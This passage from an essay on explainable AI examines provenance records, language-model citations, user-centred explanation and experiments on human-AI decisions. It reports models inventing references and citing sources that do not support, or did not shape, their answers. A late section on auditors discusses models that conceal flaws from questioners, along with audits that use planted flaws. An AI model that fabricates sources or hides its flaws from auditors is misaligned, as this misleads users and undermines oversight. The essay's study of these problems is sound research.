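The model remains a black box in the provenance record. Huynh and colleagues point out that data passed to it may have had no effect on the result. They also ask how one could tell whether a human review was meaningful, which matters because European law treats fully automated decisions differently. PROV can store when an activity started and ended, so a review that lasted two seconds would be suspicious, but a ten-minute review would prove little because the officer might have been doing something else.

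The demonstrator could answer questions in eight of the thirteen categories. The group left out the three on fairness and bias because experts do not agree on definitions, so the hospital administrator who wants to know about bias would again get no answer. It left out two others because the information came from human processes outside the software.

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, extended the approach to credit cards and school places. More than a million British parents apply for school places every year, and the decision letters contain little about why a particular child missed their first choice. Provenance is better suited to school places, because schools rank children by explicit criteria. If distance decides, the record can contain the actual reason, such as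 that the last place went to a child who lived 200 metres closer. Similarly, MYCIN's explanations worked because the steps the program recorded were also the grounds for its conclusions.

Developing an explanation took as little as two hours per sentence. Huynh and colleagues chose prepared sentences over generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and must not mislead. This is a sound choice for a rejection letter, but it limits the system to answering questions that someone anticipated.

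The 2020 project did not test whether applicants understood or wanted the answers. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) had earlier found some evidence that users care about sources. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, they studied test users of CALO, the office assistant that could buy a laptop, and identified eight themes that affected users' trust, including provenance. They concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns, but this was a forecast based on experience of one prototype. A study of what makes people trust a system also cannot establish whether they trust it at the right times, since users might have been just as pleased with a bad price quote if the assistant had named an impressive source for it.

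### Sources cited by language models

A chatbot that cites a guideline seems to provide provenance, but its citation may be taken to mean that the source exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the model used it to write the sentence. These claims can fail separately. Suppose an assistant recommends insulin for a patient with an A1C of 10.4% and cites the diabetes guideline:

| Claim | How to check it | How it could fail |
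|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look it up | There is no such guideline |
| It supports the sentence | Read the cited passage | The passage concerns another drug |
| The model used it | Change the passage and ask again | The answer stays the same |

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check, and a program can do it. Jake Linardon and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o had invented 35 of the 176 references in a set of literature reviews on mental health. Systems that search for documents before answering can largely avoid this, as long as ordinary software inserts the links and the model does not write them from memory.

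The sources an AI system cites often exist but don't support its statements. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers and found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so these rates are probably too high for today's systems. But a doctor still can't tell from a link alone whether the source supports the sentence.

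It is hardest to establish whether the model used the source. Jonas Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model finds a source for an answer it already had. In tests they published in 2025, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense, although a cited document could still correctly support the statement.

To test whether the assistant relied on the passage, an engineer could change "10%" to "12%" in its copy of the guideline. If it did rely on the passage, it should no longer recommend insulin on those grounds at 10.4%. If it still does, it may be answering from memory, or it may have noticed that the altered figure looks wrong. ContextCite, a method that Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, does something similar on a larger scale. It deletes many different combinations of sentences from the documents, measures how each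 deletion changes the probability of the original answer, and fits a simple linear model to the results, much as LIME does. Like LIME, it may miss cases where either of two passages would have been enough, because the model it fits is so simple.

For the decision about insulin, whether the current guideline supports the assistant's advice matters more than whether the model used the guideline to produce it. If the guideline recommends insulin for this patient, the doctor can follow the advice even if the model learned it elsewhere. Whether the model used the guideline matters when someone wants to know why the assistant behaved as it did, or what correcting a source would change. For example, a hospital that replaces an outdated guideline needs to know that the assistant's advice will change too.

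When a model's answer comes from its training, the answer's provenance lies in the training data. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's entire training text for passages that match its output word for word, and returns results within seconds even though the text contains trillions of words and word fragments. The search is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most leading companies do not.

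OLMoTrace's developers warn that the documents it finds did not necessarily cause the output, and that users should not treat them as citations. The phrase "high blood pressure can damage the kidneys" probably appears on thousands of web pages, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. A model can also learn a fact from a page and express it in other words, so a search for exact matches will miss that page. OLMoTrace is more useful for discovering that a surprising sentence is a copy of something, such as a joke on a forum.

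AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, need records of what they did as well as what they read. In 2025, Renan Souza and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed PROV-AGENT, which extends W3C's PROV model to cover an agent's instructions, tool calls and replies, and links them to the rest of the workflow. If one agent misreads a laboratory file and a second bases its advice on the result, an investigator can trace the error back to the file.

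Such a record has an advantage over asking the agent, because separate software can log events as they happen. But it has the same gap as the loan officer's record. If an agent opened forty documents before recommending a drug, the log will list all forty but may not show which ones influenced the recommendation.

### What people do with displayed sources

Displaying sources can help people avoid wrong answers, but it can also make them trust answers they haven't checked. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Participants relied less on the model's wrong answers when it provided sources, whereas explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong.

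In another experiment, people reported more trust in a chatbot's answers when they included citations, even random ones. Their trust fell when they checked the citations. This is compatible with the first result, because the first experiment measured whether people relied on wrong answers, while this one measured how much they said they trusted the answers. Both results are consistent with citations reassuring people who don't open them and sometimes making people who do more cautious.

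When participants in a further experiment compared pairs of answers, sources increased trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only on factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored sources on matters of opinion. Many also preferred the worse of two answers if it was clearer or more detailed.

Designers can make checking easier by displaying the evidence itself. One experimental interface splits an answer and its source documents into separate claims, then marks which claims are supported, which are unsupported, and which the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers who used it for editing tasks trusted the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface. Lower trust was appropriate if the answers contained unsupported claims. A useful further measure would be whether the researchers made fewer mistakes, because people can grow more suspicious of a text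 and still accept it to save time.

For the kidney screen, this suggests printing the guideline's sentence on insulin beside the advice, with the guideline's edition and date. A doctor can compare two sentences in a few seconds but is unlikely to open a link to a document of several hundred pages during a ten-minute appointment.

### Records that nobody can alter

A test result can be wrong for a patient even when its provenance record is complete. Suppose a nurse mislabels a tube of blood, and one patient's A1C of 10.4% enters another patient's file. Everything the record states about the laboratory, the time and the programs may still be correct. The record would help an investigator once someone suspected a mistake, but a doctor who checked only that it was complete would find nothing wrong.

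In *Directions*, Chari and colleagues propose using distributed ledgers to make records more trustworthy. A distributed ledger is a database that several organisations each keep a copy of. In a blockchain, the best-known kind, every block of entries includes a code calculated from the previous block, so nobody can change an old entry without the other organisations noticing. Chari and colleagues expect ledgers to make data and algorithms visible, prevent anyone from altering inputs and parameters, and stop the makers of outputs from disowning them. They also expect ledgers to provide "smart contracts", which are programs that run automatically when agreed conditions hold.

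The ledger does protect records against alteration, which matters most when the parties distrust each other. For example, after a patient is harmed, the software company might be tempted to replace the model's records with those of a better version. If the hospital and a regulator held copies of the ledger, the company could not do so unnoticed.

The other benefits are less certain. A ledger could make the kidney network's parameters visible to everyone with access, but it would not make them easier to understand. Patients' records could not go on an open ledger. Developers usually store only a code calculated from such data, which can later prove that a file is unchanged but reveals nothing about its contents. Permanent storage also conflicts with patients' legal rights to have their data corrected if it is wrong and, in some cases, deleted.

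Chari and colleagues write that a ledger makes it "impossible to deny the misuse of the data". That holds only for misuse that passes through the ledger, and an employee who copies the data to a memory stick leaves no entry. Chari and colleagues also suggest that these records would be essential for working out, after an accident, whether people or machines were at fault. The records could establish who did what, but fault also depends on what each of them should have done.

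Their best example is training data that turns out to be corrupted. If developers log each training run with its dataset and the model's parameters before and after, they can identify every model that learned from the bad data. This is valuable, but an ordinary log would also work if the developers were honest. Neither kind of log can separate the effect of the bad records from that of the good ones in the same run. To measure the effect of the bad records, the developers would have to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions.

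Chari and colleagues also describe a proposal for exposing fake videos. It assumes that nobody should trust a video without a traceable origin. People would then have to reject a bystander's genuine recording of an accident if the phone had not registered it, while a staged video with a perfect record would pass.

A hospital that trusts its own staff could get most of the protection more cheaply by signing each record electronically and depositing the resulting codes with an outside organisation, which could detect any later change. The addresses of nanopublications offer similar protection for published facts.

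None of these methods would have caught the wrong label on the tube. A ledger would preserve the false A1C just as it would a true one, and the hospital could correct it only by adding a new entry. PROV has a relation for marking one entity as a revision of another. The program that writes the doctor's explanation would have to check for revisions each time it ran, and warn any doctor who had already read the old figure.

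## The argument for user-centred explanation and the evidence on decisions

A warning that a laboratory has corrected a blood test is useful because it can change what the doctor does. Much of what a system could display would not affect the doctor's decision. For example, a doctor may understand a list of attributions, have time to read it and be able to trace every item to its source, and still choose the same treatment as without it. Researchers who called for user-centred explanation expected that starting from the user would make explanations more useful, but many of the experiments relevant to this claim came later.

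### The call to start from users

In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, Alan Cooper blames hard-to-use software on programmers who design it for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed his title for the subtitle of *Explainable AI* and argued that AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations. They scored 22 papers from the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI, 17 of which were on topic. Five of the 17 cited research on how people explain things, but only one of them based its method on that research. Four used data from experiments on people's behaviour, and ten others could have but did not.

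The survey was small, and Miller and colleagues call it merely illustrative. They also scored papers narrowly, giving Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introducing LIME no credit for using social science, although it reported several experiments with people.

Miller and colleagues also wanted researchers to use what psychologists know about how people judge explanations. For example, people often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one, and Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is trust. This advice is risky because a designer who followed it could produce the false paragraph about blood pressure, which is simple and easy to trust. However, they also recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, one of which is to say only what you believe.

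According to Chari and colleagues, Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton similarly urged researchers, in a 2017 survey, to borrow from fields that already had a literature on explanation, such as context-aware systems and case-based reasoning. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one.

In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter ask whether researchers' explanations are useful to the people affected by a decision, who may want to contest it. They favour contrastive explanations, partly because it is easier to explain why one applicant was refused and another accepted than to explain the whole model. They acknowledge the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts. This objection matters little to a designer, because a contrastive explanation can be easier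 to produce whether or not it needs a new theory.

The most concrete of these early proposals came from Ribera and Lapedriza (2019), in *Can we do better explanations?* They argued that one explanation cannot serve everybody, and proposed a different kind for each of three groups, with its own test:

| Users | Explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and AI researchers | Inspection of the model, and simpler models that imitate it | Whether the explanation covers different scenarios |
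| Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers | A conversation or an interactive display in the terms of their field | Comprehension, performance and a survey of trust |
| Lay users | Several counterfactuals, from which they pick the most relevant | A satisfaction questionnaire |

Explanations for lay users are tested least strictly, since a false explanation can satisfy these users, even though their loans and diagnoses are at stake.

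Two more recent papers extend the call for user-centred explanation to large language models and to research on how models work internally. Kim and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose "agentic interpretability", in which the language model takes the initiative in a conversation, works out what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to help them understand its behaviour better. As in teaching, success depends on what the learner has understood.

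Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability work by its actionability. A finding about a model is actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability research. They rate work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

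Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. A method should outperform the ordinary alternative, such as rewriting the instructions given to a language model. On the kidney screen, an alternative to a list of attributions would be one sentence stating how often the score is wrong.

### The shared argument

These papers differ in detail, but together they make an argument with four steps:

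1. Explanations exist to help someone understand or do something.
2. What helps depends on the person and the task.
3. Explanation methods that start from the model do not reliably help.
4. Designers should therefore start from users, and test explanations with them.

Even if methods that start from the model fail, the argument does not show that methods that start from the user would succeed. Testing explanations with users is worthwhile whichever approach turns out better, but the case for designing them from the user's side needs evidence that such explanations do more good than those that start from the model.

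### What people want explanations for

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for an average of 72 minutes each, to find out what people would do with explanations. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system's recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each looked at a mock screen and described what they would do with it.

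The resulting catalogue links 60 actions to the 12 categories of information that people relied on to take them. Some actions take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The rest are changes in the person's thinking. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, struggled to name an action and settled on trusting the application more.

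Counting a change of mind as an action makes the standard very easy to meet. An explanation that made a doctor trust a bad score would qualify. The catalogue also records what people expect to do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they do on a busy ward. Mansi and colleagues did not measure whether any of the actions led to better decisions.

It is more useful as a planning tool. A designer can use it to write down in advance what each piece of information should lead users to do, then check whether they do it. If the kidney screen includes a note that the model did not use laboratory results, for example, doctors should open those results more often. If they don't, the note isn't serving its purpose.

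People also do not always want an explanation, as Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) point out in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*. They apply a theory by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by guessing how it will affect their actions, feelings and understanding. These guesses are often wrong. A patient may skip the part of an explanation about kidney failure because it is frightening. A doctor who has used a tool for months may believe they already know how it works. Someone who dislikes a forecast may repeatedly ask why the system made it, even though they cannot change the outcome.

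Beretta and Rinzivillo present no new data, so they do not establish how common this is. But the idea fits an older finding, mentioned by Ribera and Lapedriza, that people tend to ask for an explanation only when a result surprises them. If so, a doctor will accept a wrong score when it matches what they expected, and question a correct one when it doesn't.

This is a problem for designers who rely on users' questions to decide what to explain. A doctor who does not doubt the score will not ask how often it is wrong, so the screen has to display that figure by default.

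Another objection, based on a view held by Kim and colleagues, is that understanding can be worth having even if nobody acts on it. One of their examples builds on a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version that identifies what a player almost understands and sets puzzles at that level. They worry that people will fall further behind the systems they use, and see such teaching as a way to keep up.

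The interpretability researcher David Bau defends curiosity on different grounds, that nobody can yet tell which discoveries about models will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all research must have an immediate use. Bau's argument is a good defence of basic research, but it does not extend to a list of attributions on a hospital screen, which someone put there for a purpose. Understanding that is valued for itself also still needs to be tested. The grandmasters' understanding is worth having whether or not they win more games, and puzzles can test whether they have it.

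The claim that different users need different explanations is less controversial, since a patient and an engineer plainly do. The practical question is how many versions are worth building. Ribera and Lapedriza expect separate explanations to be easier to design, because each has a narrower purpose. Each one may be easier, but someone still has to build them all and keep them consistent. Their three user groups may also be too few. The doctors in Mansi and colleagues' study ranged from first-year residents to people with more than thirty years' experience, yet all would count as domain experts.

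### What an ideal reasoner gains from an explanation

Before testing whether an explanation helps, one can work out how much it could help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, did this with decision theory. They imagined an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant probabilities and always makes the choice with the highest expected payoff. With information V, this reasoner can expect a payoff of

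R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

Here s is the true state of the world (such as whether the patient has a disease), a is a possible choice, and u(a, s) is the payoff of that choice in that state. The inner part of the formula finds the best choice for one piece of information. The outer E averages the results over all the information the reasoner might receive.

Let X be the patient's data, Ŷ the model's prediction, and Z an explanation that a program computes from these two. Guo and colleagues prove that

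R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation has no value to the ideal reasoner. Anyone with the data, the prediction and unlimited ability to calculate could work out the explanation without being shown it, so seeing it cannot change their estimate of how likely the disease is. The best choice and its expected payoff therefore stay the same too. Guo and colleagues call the explanation a "garbling" of the data and the prediction, an economics term for a signal made by processing another signal, a step that can lose information but not add it.

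In one example, a doctor has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Going without one is worth 0.5 either way. The ideal reasoner therefore orders a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease, and the data divide all patients into two equal groups, one with a 60% risk and one with a 20% risk. These percentages are invented, but the payoffs are from Guo and colleagues.

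| Information | Risk of disease | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% for everyone | No biopsy | 0.50 |
| Patient's data | 60% for half, 20% for half | Biopsy for the first half only | ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.55 |
| Data and a heatmap | The same | The same | 0.55 |
| Data, heatmap and the scan's provenance | 90% for a quarter, 30% for a quarter, 20% for half | Biopsy for the first quarter only | ¼ × 0.90 + ¾ × 0.50 = 0.60 |

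The heatmap colours the parts of the scan that most influenced the prediction. A program computed it from the scan and the prediction, so the heatmap leaves every patient in the same risk group, and the payoff stays at 0.55.

The bottom row of the table extends Guo and colleagues' reasoning to provenance, which they do not discuss. Suppose half the scans in the 60% group came from an old machine that often produces false shadows, and nothing in the patients' data identifies the machine. A record of which machine took each scan then divides the group into patients with a 90% risk and patients with a 30% risk. The doctor can spare the second group a biopsy, which raises the expected payoff to 0.60. Provenance helps even an ideal reasoner in this case because it adds a fact about each patient's scan that the data lacked.

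Some provenance does not have this effect. A guideline's text is the same for every patient, so naming its edition and authors cannot help distinguish one patient from another. The guideline's advice would also add nothing for an ideal reasoner, who would already know what each test result implies. A real doctor might not know this. A doctor who could not interpret the data would order no biopsies and expect 0.50. A guideline that explained how to recognise the 60% group would raise this to 0.55, but it would add nothing for a colleague who already knew how to recognise that group.

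An explanation computed from the data can help a real doctor in the same way, by making information already in the data easier to use. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who might benefit. The first sees only a blurred version of the data, as a tired doctor might when reading a complicated scan, and a heatmap could direct their attention to the important part. The second knows the probabilities but makes mistakes in choosing, and could use the explanation to judge whether to trust the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model cannot make that judgement, because they have nothing to compare the explanation with.

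By the theorem, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from heatmaps, attributions or even the model's predictions, since all of these are calculated from those inputs. Hospitals buy risk models because doctors are not ideal reasoners, so the theorem does not show that explanations are useless to them. It is more useful for setting a limit on how much an explanation can help. In the biopsy example, no explanation computed from the data could take any doctor above 0.55, so a doctor who already achieves 0.54 could gain at most 0.01. A doctor who ordered a biopsy for everyone would expect only 0.40 and could gain as much as 0.15.

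The payoffs are crude. Guo and colleagues give every patient without a biopsy the same payoff of 0.5 because nobody finds out whether the disease was present. But a patient with an untreated disease is worse off than a healthy patient who avoided a needless biopsy, even if nobody knows it. More realistic payoffs would change all the figures in the table and the risk at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile, but the theorem would still hold.

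### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier experiments to measure how much explanations had helped real people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw a heatmap of the ten words the model weighted most, some saw ten words marked at random, and others saw two similar reviews for comparison. In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative, with one of four kinds of explanation.

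| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Real heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Opinion of a book | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | All include or touch zero |
| Opinion of a beer | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.03 to +0.01 overall |

A gain of ten percentage points is substantial and counts against any claim that explanations built from the model never help. But random highlights, which contained no information about how the model worked or which reviews were fake, produced about two thirds of that gain. The intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap, so the true difference between them could be very small.

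One possible reason is that any highlighting made people take the AI system's prediction more seriously, which would help in this task because people are bad at it. In a separate experiment by Cabrera and colleagues on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI system 73% of the time, so almost anything that led people to agree with the system would have made them more accurate. Agreeing with the system more often would have made them less accurate on a task where it did worse than they did.

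An experimenter who compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap would have credited all ten points to the explanation's content. Drug trials use placebos to avoid this mistake, but few tests of explanations include an equivalent control.

The results for books and beer are close to zero because people already understood the reviews. Guo and colleagues estimated that almost all of the explanations could add little or nothing to people's own judgements. They conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing outcome before anyone ran the experiment. That is plausible, but they already knew the outcome, so a prediction about a new experiment would be more convincing.

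One of the four kinds of explanation consisted of highlights chosen by human experts, and it did no better than the others. This is a reason to doubt that an explanation helps just because a person produced it. It is not a direct test of user-centred explanation, because the experts were not designing for a particular user's needs.

### A hundred experiments together

The largest review of this kind of evidence is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 74 papers with 106 experiments, which gave them 370 separate results. (Guo and colleagues mistakenly refer to 370 studies.)

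Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23. On average, then, an organisation that cared only about performance on these tasks would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone than to combine them.

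Explanations from the system made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI systems divide the work.

That advice goes further than the result supports. The analysis compared experiments that had explanations with others that did not, but the experiments also differed in tasks and participants. It put all explanations in one category, so heatmaps copied from a software library counted the same as explanations designed with doctors. The results also varied enormously, by more than chance could account for. An average near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that good ones help and bad ones harm. The review does show that adding an explanation of some kind, as researchers did in these years, is not a reliable way to improve decisions.

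Whether the person or the AI system was better to begin with had a much stronger influence. When people alone did better than the system, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone, by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns using the same screen and kind of participants. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. With the fake hotel reviews, people with the system's help were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for the system alone.

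Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the system. This matters more now that AI systems outperform people at more tasks. If doctors are worse than the system at a task, and an explanation does not help them recognise the system's mistakes, their corrections will do more harm than good.

Some individual experiments have found that explanations help people judge predictions. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) describes a program that justifies predictions to people without machine learning expertise, using ordinary language and facts from the relevant field. The program significantly improved people's ability to tell whether a prediction was accurate. This is one of the few results that directly support user-centred design, and the experiment measured the relevant outcome.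 The radiologists cited by Hatherley and colleagues also did better with highlighted regions. In Sunnie Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, explanations increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

The newest analysis offers a possible reason for such mixed results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined Vaccaro and colleagues' 74 papers and found only ten with experiments in which participants were given the correct answer after each case. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning whether they had been right.

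| Explanation given, and | Number of results | Combination compared with the better of the two alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference when there was no explanation. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience to recognise a reliable one. A doctor who sees a skull fracture in the kidney model's explanation may only suspect that the score is wrong, but learning that the patient stayed healthy gives the doctor a reason to distrust the next score based on a skull fracture.

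The idea is attractive, but the evidence is still thin. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback are compatible with no benefit. No experiment in the collection randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something other than feedback may explain the better results in the experiments that included it. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues checked twelve other characteristics of the experiments, but they agree that only a direct experiment can show whether feedback is the cause.

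Feedback is also harder to provide in a clinic. The kidney model predicts disease within a year, so a doctor will have seen hundreds of other patients before learning the outcome. And if a doctor acts on a high score and the patient stays well, the score may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Hospitals could avoid both problems by letting doctors practise on old cases with known outcomes, in which the treating doctors had no score to act on.

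### Auditors and deceptive models

The case for starting from the model is strongest when the system may be hiding something. If a company asks a language model to explain its own behaviour, and the model has learned to conceal a flaw, a conversation well suited to the user would make the deception more effective. Kim and colleagues accept that direct inspection may be better for such audits, partly because a conversation can miss important behaviour that nobody thinks to ask about.

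Kim and colleagues also suggest questioning a model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery to learn what each area does. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes that it might not expect but the researchers could see. They propose this as a research direction and have not tested it.

Inspecting a model can still be useful to an auditor under Guo and colleagues' theorem. They count a model's internal activity among the things that its input and prediction determine, which is true when everyone knows which model is running. An auditor doesn't know this, and two models can give the same answer to the same question but differ inside, so their internal activity can contain something new even for an ideal reasoner. The auditor wants to learn about the network itself, unlike the doctor, who wants to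 learn about the patient and for whom the network's internal activity is only a calculation on data about the patient.

Guo and colleagues' own audit experiment fits this. They trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor, a third language model called Qwen3-14B, saw a prompt and one model's continuation and had to decide which model had written it. In some conditions it also received descriptions of the features most active inside the model that wrote the text. For an ideal reasoner, the three most active features contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen3-14B left most of that information unused. Its accuracy did not improve with one feature, and it rose by two percentage points with three features and by four with five. A human auditor might do better or worse, and Hong and Roth's results give reason not to assume that people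 and language models read explanations alike.

An auditor is also a user, with a task and limited time. The auditing objection is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of itself, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing with users. An audit tool passes such a test if auditors who have it find more hidden flaws than auditors who don't. Researchers can only score the auditors' answers if they planted the flaws themselves, as Guo and colleagues did, and a tool that finds planted flaws may still miss the ones that arise by accident.

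Conversational explanations are harder to test than charts because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the user's replies are part of the method. No two people get the same explanation, so an experiment is difficult to repeat. The researchers suggest using language models in place of some of the human participants, and measuring results such as whether developers fix a faulty model faster. The second suggestion is better, because the speed of a repair does not depend on how each conversation went. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end for other people to check.

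### A test for the kidney explanation

Miller and colleagues did not want every paper to include an experiment with people, since these take time and a rough check is enough for an early idea. A hospital about to show an explanation to its doctors needs more than a rough check.

Following Guo and colleagues' method, the hospital would first give doctors past cases without any explanation and record their decisions. It would then estimate how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information. If the doctors did nearly as well, no rearrangement of that information will help much, and the hospital can skip a larger experiment.

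If the gap is large, the hospital could randomly divide the doctors into groups. One group would see only the score, another would see the score with the explanation, and a third would see the score with a dummy explanation that lists factors at random. The random heatmaps are the reason for including the dummy. If doctors do as well with the dummy as with the real explanation, the content of the real explanation is not what helps. A fourth group could see only the score and its error rate, which is the kind of simple alternative that Orgad and colleagues want researchers to beat.

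The cases must include many wrong scores, and the hospital should count how often doctors follow wrong scores separately from how often they follow right ones. Otherwise, an explanation that only made doctors follow scores more often would look like a success whenever the model was usually right. Half of each group could learn the outcome after every case, which would directly test the effect of feedback, as Berger and colleagues ask.

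The kidney network would probably not reach the larger experiment. It ranked patients only a little better than guessing, so its score contains little for an explanation to convey. The A1C result is more promising, because it was not among the network's inputs and would tell a doctor who had not yet seen it something new about the patient.
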